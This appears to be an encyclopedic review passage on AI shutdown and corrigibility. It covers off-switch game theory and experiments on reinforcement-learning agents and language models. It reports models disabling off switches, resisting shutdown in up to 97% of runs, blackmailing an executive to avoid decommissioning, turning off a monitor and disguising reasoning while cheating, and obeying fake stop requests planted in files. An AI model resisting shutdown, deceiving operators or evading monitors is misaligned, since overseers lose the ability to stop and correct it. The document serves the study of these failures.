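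Carey and Everitt (2023) prove a version of the reassuring view in *Human Control*. An agent benefits the human if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse, even if it ignores commands, provided that shutting down is itself safe. But people lose some control over such an agent. For example, a chatbot that has worked out what a user wants could manipulate the user into giving the wrong instruction, do the opposite and still produce the right result. If the user came to care about being obeyed, the same behaviour would do harm.

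### More rounds, costly questions and private information

The original game lasts one round. In a longer game, a robot that is told to switch off after proposing one action has a reason to stay on and propose another. If the second action also has a 60% chance of being worth +10, asking a faultless human about it adds an expected value of 6. Letting the human answer "not that, but stay on" removes the robot's reason to resist shutdown, because a faultless human would then order a shutdown only if nothing else was worth trying.

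The original game also has no penalty for asking. If it had one, the robot at 60% confidence would consult the human who errs only if the penalty were less than 2, the difference in expected payoff between deferring and acting. Some reduction in deference is desirable, since a warehouse robot that asked before moving every box would be of little use.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files from a user's computer. Only the user knows the operating system's version, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

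| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so the user agrees. The overall average is 1. Although the assistant and user are both rational and want the same thing, their best plan is for the assistant to bypass the user half the time. The assistant runs legacy code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer that any code the assistant asks about is modern, and agrees only on version 2.0, which raises the overall average to 1.75.

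Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant loses nothing by always deferring to a human who knows everything it knows. But giving the human more information can also reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user sees the full number, the assistant does best to run one type of code without asking. Letting the assistant communicate more can also reduce deference. An assistant that can report everything it has seen can always defer without loss, but adding one message to a more limited channel can turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does.

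The assistant bypasses the switch only when doing so raises the payoff it shares with the human, so by the game's own measure the human loses nothing. Garber and colleagues respond that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so designers may still want to give up some payoff for more deference.

### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a goal in itself, so it no longer depends on what the agent knows. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, making only true statements, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for failure on any objective above it. This requires an upper limit on how much the task can be worth.

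In the earlier example, the robot at 95% confidence gained 1.5 by bypassing the human who errs. Under Nayebi's scheme, the robot scores +1 on the first objective, deference, if it waits and −1 if it acts alone. With a weight of 50 on deference and 1 on the task, bypassing the human would still gain the robot 1.5 on the task but lose it 100 on deference.

Nayebi proves that in a single round of the game with private information, an agent following the best policy always waits, preserves the switch and tells the truth, and otherwise does the task as well as possible. This holds whatever each side knows, and even if the human errs. If the agent has learned the objectives imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the bound on its probability of failure rises in proportion to the agent's error. Another theorem extends the guarantees to many rounds and to agents that create other agents.

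An agent can be corrigible and still do harm on average. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human stops the agent whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping, and that stopping is safe. Designers also have to train the five objectives accurately. A large error in the deference objective would undo the guarantee, much as the sign error did in Carey's example. The proofs also don't protect an agent from attackers who rewrite its objectives. Nayebi shows that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified this way will ever violate corrigibility.

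### Misleading the operator

The 2016 theorem takes the rule for starting an interruption as given and does not require the operator to be well informed. It still holds if the operator never presses the button because the agent's reports are false.

An agent could mislead its operator to avoid having its off switch pressed. The theorem's agent has no learned reason to do this, because presses do not lower the values it learns. But an agent could also mislead its operator because doing so serves the task, and the theorem does not rule this out. Carey and Everitt use the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. If false claims keep people talking, the chatbot will learn to make them through Q-learning, even if it has no off switch. If it does have one, a user who believes the claims may see no reason to press it. This still meets the theorem's standard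 of success, since the chatbot has learned the best policy for its reward. Soares and colleagues' criterion against manipulation would rule out both kinds of deception.

Carey and Everitt define a stronger property, shutdown instructability, with three requirements. The agent must always shut itself down, along with any agents it has created, when the human asks. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever their information implies that carrying on would be worse. This test uses the agent's actual behaviour, so a user who trusts a chatbot that lies may not be vigilant. Finally, the agent must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down must not leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline. Otherwise, it could make itself indispensable, for example by taking over an electricity network so that nobody could safely turn it off.

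These requirements guarantee that the human does not lose on average. A vigilant human asks the agent to stop whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, and the agent obeys. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which is safe under the caution requirement.

A safely interruptible agent does not fully meet even the first requirement while it is still learning, because some presses of the off switch must fail. It also has no reason to keep the operator informed or to make its shutdown safe. Nayebi's truthfulness objective helps with the second requirement, but it penalises only false statements, so an agent could still mislead people by leaving things out.

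Shutdown instructability does not rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might let it continue because the benefits outweigh the harm.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the task reward subject to the three requirements. It is guaranteed to work if any policy can satisfy them, but checking vigilance and caution exactly requires the human's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, using interpretability tools to detect lies, and favouring actions with small or reversible effects. They expect some existing methods to fall short because the guarantee requires the human to be vigilant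 with probability one.

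## Experiments on learning agents and language models

In 2017, DeepMind researchers, including Orseau, used one of the small simulated worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* to test whether learning agents would disable their own off switch. An agent walks through a warehouse corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point with every step. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable this interruption by pressing a button away from the direct path.

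Leaving aside the points lost by walking, an agent that ignores the button gets 50 points half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −25. An agent that presses the button always gets 50. A reward maximiser will therefore press it, while a safely interruptible agent will walk straight to the goal.

The researchers trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both estimated values with a neural network instead of a table. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an off-policy agent based on Q-learning, did not. Rainbow's result matches what Orseau and Armstrong had proved for Q-learning with a table of values.

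Rainbow passed only after the researchers changed which action it learned from. Suppose the agent chooses to go left, but the interruption substitutes "up", which leaves it stuck in place. If Rainbow credits the result to "left", it learns that going left often fails. It has to credit the result to "up", the action that was executed. The researchers also turned off Rainbow's standard method of adding up rewards from several steps before each update, because it makes the algorithm partly on-policy. An engineer who picks an off-policy algorithm therefore still has to check how it records overrides.

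### A cart that stays to the left

Richard Möhn looked for the same effect in cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. In one version, an interruption ended the episode whenever the cart went more than one unit to the right. If the algorithm learned to avoid interruptions, the cart should have spent more time on the left. Möhn trained each algorithm for at least 156 rounds of 200 episodes and measured the cart's average position, with negative numbers meaning left of centre.

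| Algorithm | Without interruptions | With interruptions | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ), a variant of Sarsa | −0.056 | −0.116 | −0.060 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | −0.087 |

Both carts moved left, and the shift was larger for Q-learning, the algorithm that is supposed to ignore interruptions. But the shifts were small compared with the standard deviations of the positions (0.37 to 0.49). Möhn's first version of the experiment had given quite different numbers on every run, and the second left Möhn with "more questions than answers". In one case, the distribution of positions under Q-learning held steady for six million steps and then started changing again.

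The first version also mistakenly counted the time that an uninterrupted cart spent back on the left after crossing the line, though an interrupted cart could not return. Möhn, posting as rmoehn on the forum LessWrong, explained that this could make even a perfectly interruptible algorithm look biased. With that time excluded, it was no longer obvious that interruptions pushed the cart left.

Even a clear shift would not have contradicted the theorem. The 2016 definition compares the value of policies, and a cart that balances the pole slightly left of centre can score as well as one in the middle. The interruption also ended the episode instead of handing control to another policy, so Q-learning could attribute the lost reward to moving right. Möhn listed a test with the 2016 scheme as future work.

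### What the algorithm optimises

*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed its results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt tested this explanation by training four algorithms on the same corridor for 100 million steps. The two on-policy algorithms were standard Sarsa and a modified form that, like Safe Sarsa, draws the next action from the agent's own policy.

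They ran the same algorithms in a world with a flask of whisky on the way to a pot of gold. In the original, larger version of this test, the whisky is worth 5 points and the gold 50. An agent that drinks the whisky then moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the gold, so a sensible agent walks around the flask.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
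| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, next action from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Standard Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The two forms of Sarsa are both on-policy but behave in opposite ways, so the original explanation fails. The results fit Langlois and Everitt's proofs that Q-learning and the modified Sarsa ignore overrides, while evolution strategies take full account of them. Standard Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, so it will take a detour to disable a switch but won't change its present action to avoid triggering an override.

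The result for the modified Sarsa is the least certain. Some of its runs alternated between strategies, and the average chance of disabling the switch rose near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt think this probably happened because they kept the learning rate fixed, whereas their proof requires it to shrink.

No algorithm behaved correctly in both worlds. Q-learning leaves the switch alone because it estimates the value of its actions as if nothing will interfere with them. It also drinks the whisky, because the same assumption implies that it will walk straight to the gold afterwards.

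Designers can get both behaviours by choosing what the agent records. If Q-learning records the action it chose, the stumbling counts as an effect of the whisky, and the agent learns to avoid the flask. If it records the action executed, as Rainbow did in the corridor, it ignores the override. But designers have to know in advance which changes to its actions the agent should ignore. Recording the chosen action also fails for some overrides, such as when a supervisor inspects the agent's whole policy before deciding whether to step in.

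In another of their tests, where the reward was flawed, the pure reward maximiser learned to behave well only where a supervisor checked it.

### Agents that can refuse

The agents in these small worlds could not choose whether an interruption took effect. Hudson gave agents that choice to test the corrigibility transformation, which scores every action as if the agent will refuse a shutdown and adds a small bonus for accepting. Two tiles on the way to the goal each had a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal, one through an approved channel and the other through an unapproved one. Each tile had a button that disabled it. Hudson wanted the agent to disable only the unapproved channel and to accept any shutdown sent through the approved one.

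Hudson trained five kinds of agent 64 times each. When only the approved channel was active, the agent with the transformed goal accepted a shutdown in 92% of runs, about as often as a signal came. None of the others accepted in more than 10% of runs. The ordinary agent mostly refused, and so did the two agents rewarded for accepting, one with a small reward and the other with a large one. The fifth agent could not refuse a signal, which gave it a reason to stop the signal from arriving, and it disabled the approved channel in 80% of runs.

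The agent with the large reward is a weaker comparison than it seems, because it evidently had too little training to learn which choice gave the most reward. It received 128 points for accepting a shutdown and at most 32 for reaching the goal, yet it refused in 83% of runs. All the agents had first practised refusing for 512 episodes, and this one then trained for only 1,024 more. With enough training, it should accept every shutdown and also go back to the tile to look for one, which Hudson would not want either.

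In a second world, the agent earned a point for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. The agent with the transformed goal accepted an update in 95% to 98% of test episodes, compared with about 5% for the ordinary agent. The agent that could not refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, a large reward for accepting worked almost as well as the transformation, with updates in 96% of episodes, but the rate fell to 74% where fruit was scarce.

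Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using 64 programming problems that nobody can solve honestly. Hudson prompted the models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected cheating. When the models could turn the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time on average, with rates from 33% for GPT-OSS-120B to 100% for GLM-5-Turbo. When the prompt included a version of the transformed goal, the average fell to 1%. The share of cheating attempts in which they tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

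This drop is weak evidence about the transformation itself, because the models may have just followed the instructions in each prompt. The new prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to do it, while the old one told them to avoid getting caught. Hudson expects that training a model on the transformed goal would make it learn the goal more robustly, but has not yet tested this.

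### Language models told of a coming shutdown

A language model can read about a shutdown before it happens, even if nobody has ever interrupted it. The 2016 theorem does not cover this case because it concerns what an agent learns from repeated overrides. In most shutdown tests, a model that has already finished training reads a message and responds, so its resistance or compliance neither refutes nor confirms the theorem.

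Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind, published in 2026 as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

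*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, says the same study covered more than 100,000 trials. It gives a higher figure, with some models resisting shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it. The researchers varied the instruction's wording and its place in the prompt, which may explain the difference. *The Law of Stop* argues that a model treats any instruction, however firmly worded, as one more consideration to weigh.

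In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) offer a simpler explanation than a drive to survive: the user asked for both the maths problems and the shutdown without making clear which matters more. They rebuilt the test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted the model as compliant only if it went straight to the step that would shut it down, so saving its answers first counted as a failure.

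| What the model was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| In advance, to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That shutdown comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the resistance, since many of the failures were attempts to submit answers early or save them. In a third of the failures in the first version, the model also raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real challenge. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, neither of which resisted in 500 runs.

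These results make a strong survival drive unlikely in the models tested. A model with such a drive should have resisted when it learned that a newer model would replace it, or when it had finished its task and had nothing else to lose. The results don't rule out a weak preference for staying on. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their wording would work everywhere, but in their tests it worked better than the original researchers' clarified prompts.

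One commenter on the post objected that people worry about exactly this reasoning, where a model works out that a shutdown would interfere with its task. The model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive if it rediscovers the value of staying on each time somebody gives it a goal. One of the researchers replied that the danger is much smaller if an instruction can reliably put shutdown first. They disagree about whether such instructions will keep working as models take on longer tasks, which a test with a few maths problems can't settle.

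Ambiguous instructions explain the results of Anthropic's blackmail experiments less well. Its researchers placed models in a simulated company that planned to decommission them. According to *The Law of Stop*, leading models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. Most models still did so when they were given no explicit goal and told that their replacement would have the same aims. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the scenario made harmful action the only way for a model to preserve its goal. The models may have been solving the problem they were given. The review rates the evidence for self-preservation as weak.

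### Stop requests during ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models on programming work. They inserted a request to stop into recorded sessions and looked at what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 trials, testing each model on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six versions of the request and ten positions in each session.

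Overall, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test with no signature to check, and another in which they hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the model read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

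| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

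When a stop request has no signature, a model that ignores it may be resisting its operator or protecting the task from an impostor. In tests without signatures, Fable 5, made by Anthropic, ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests but stopped for only one fake, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine requests and most of the fakes. When a signature was available, Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request on these tasks, so its earlier failures to stop probably had more to do with doubts about the sender than with resistance to stopping.

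Doubts about the sender don't explain every failure. In SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Across the three collections, between 12% and 26% of the failures included a statement that the task came first. In others, the model wrote that the work was nearly done. Some models treated a warning about their computing budget as a reason to work faster, although the warning ended with an order to stop. These are the reasons the models wrote down, and they may not be the real causes. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model kept issuing commands, so an operator who watched only for open refusals would have missed them.

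Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the best guide to how the tested models behave in practice, although those models may not judge transcripts as the other two did.

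*ShutdownMod* tests only what a model does once a request arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to make one would get a perfect score. The models also had only the goals in their prompts, so the test can't show how a model would behave if it had picked up a different goal in training.

Some evidence suggests that training affects what models say about shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires from 2023 in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. But a stated preference does not establish a motive, and the questionnaires did not test the effect of interruptions.

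These experiments also don't answer the question that Orseau and Armstrong left open about policy search. Developers use reinforcement learning to make language models better at tasks, and if the method rewards each whole attempt by its final score, interruptions during training could teach a model to avoid them. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, interrupt only one of them, and compare how the two behave when nobody interrupts either.
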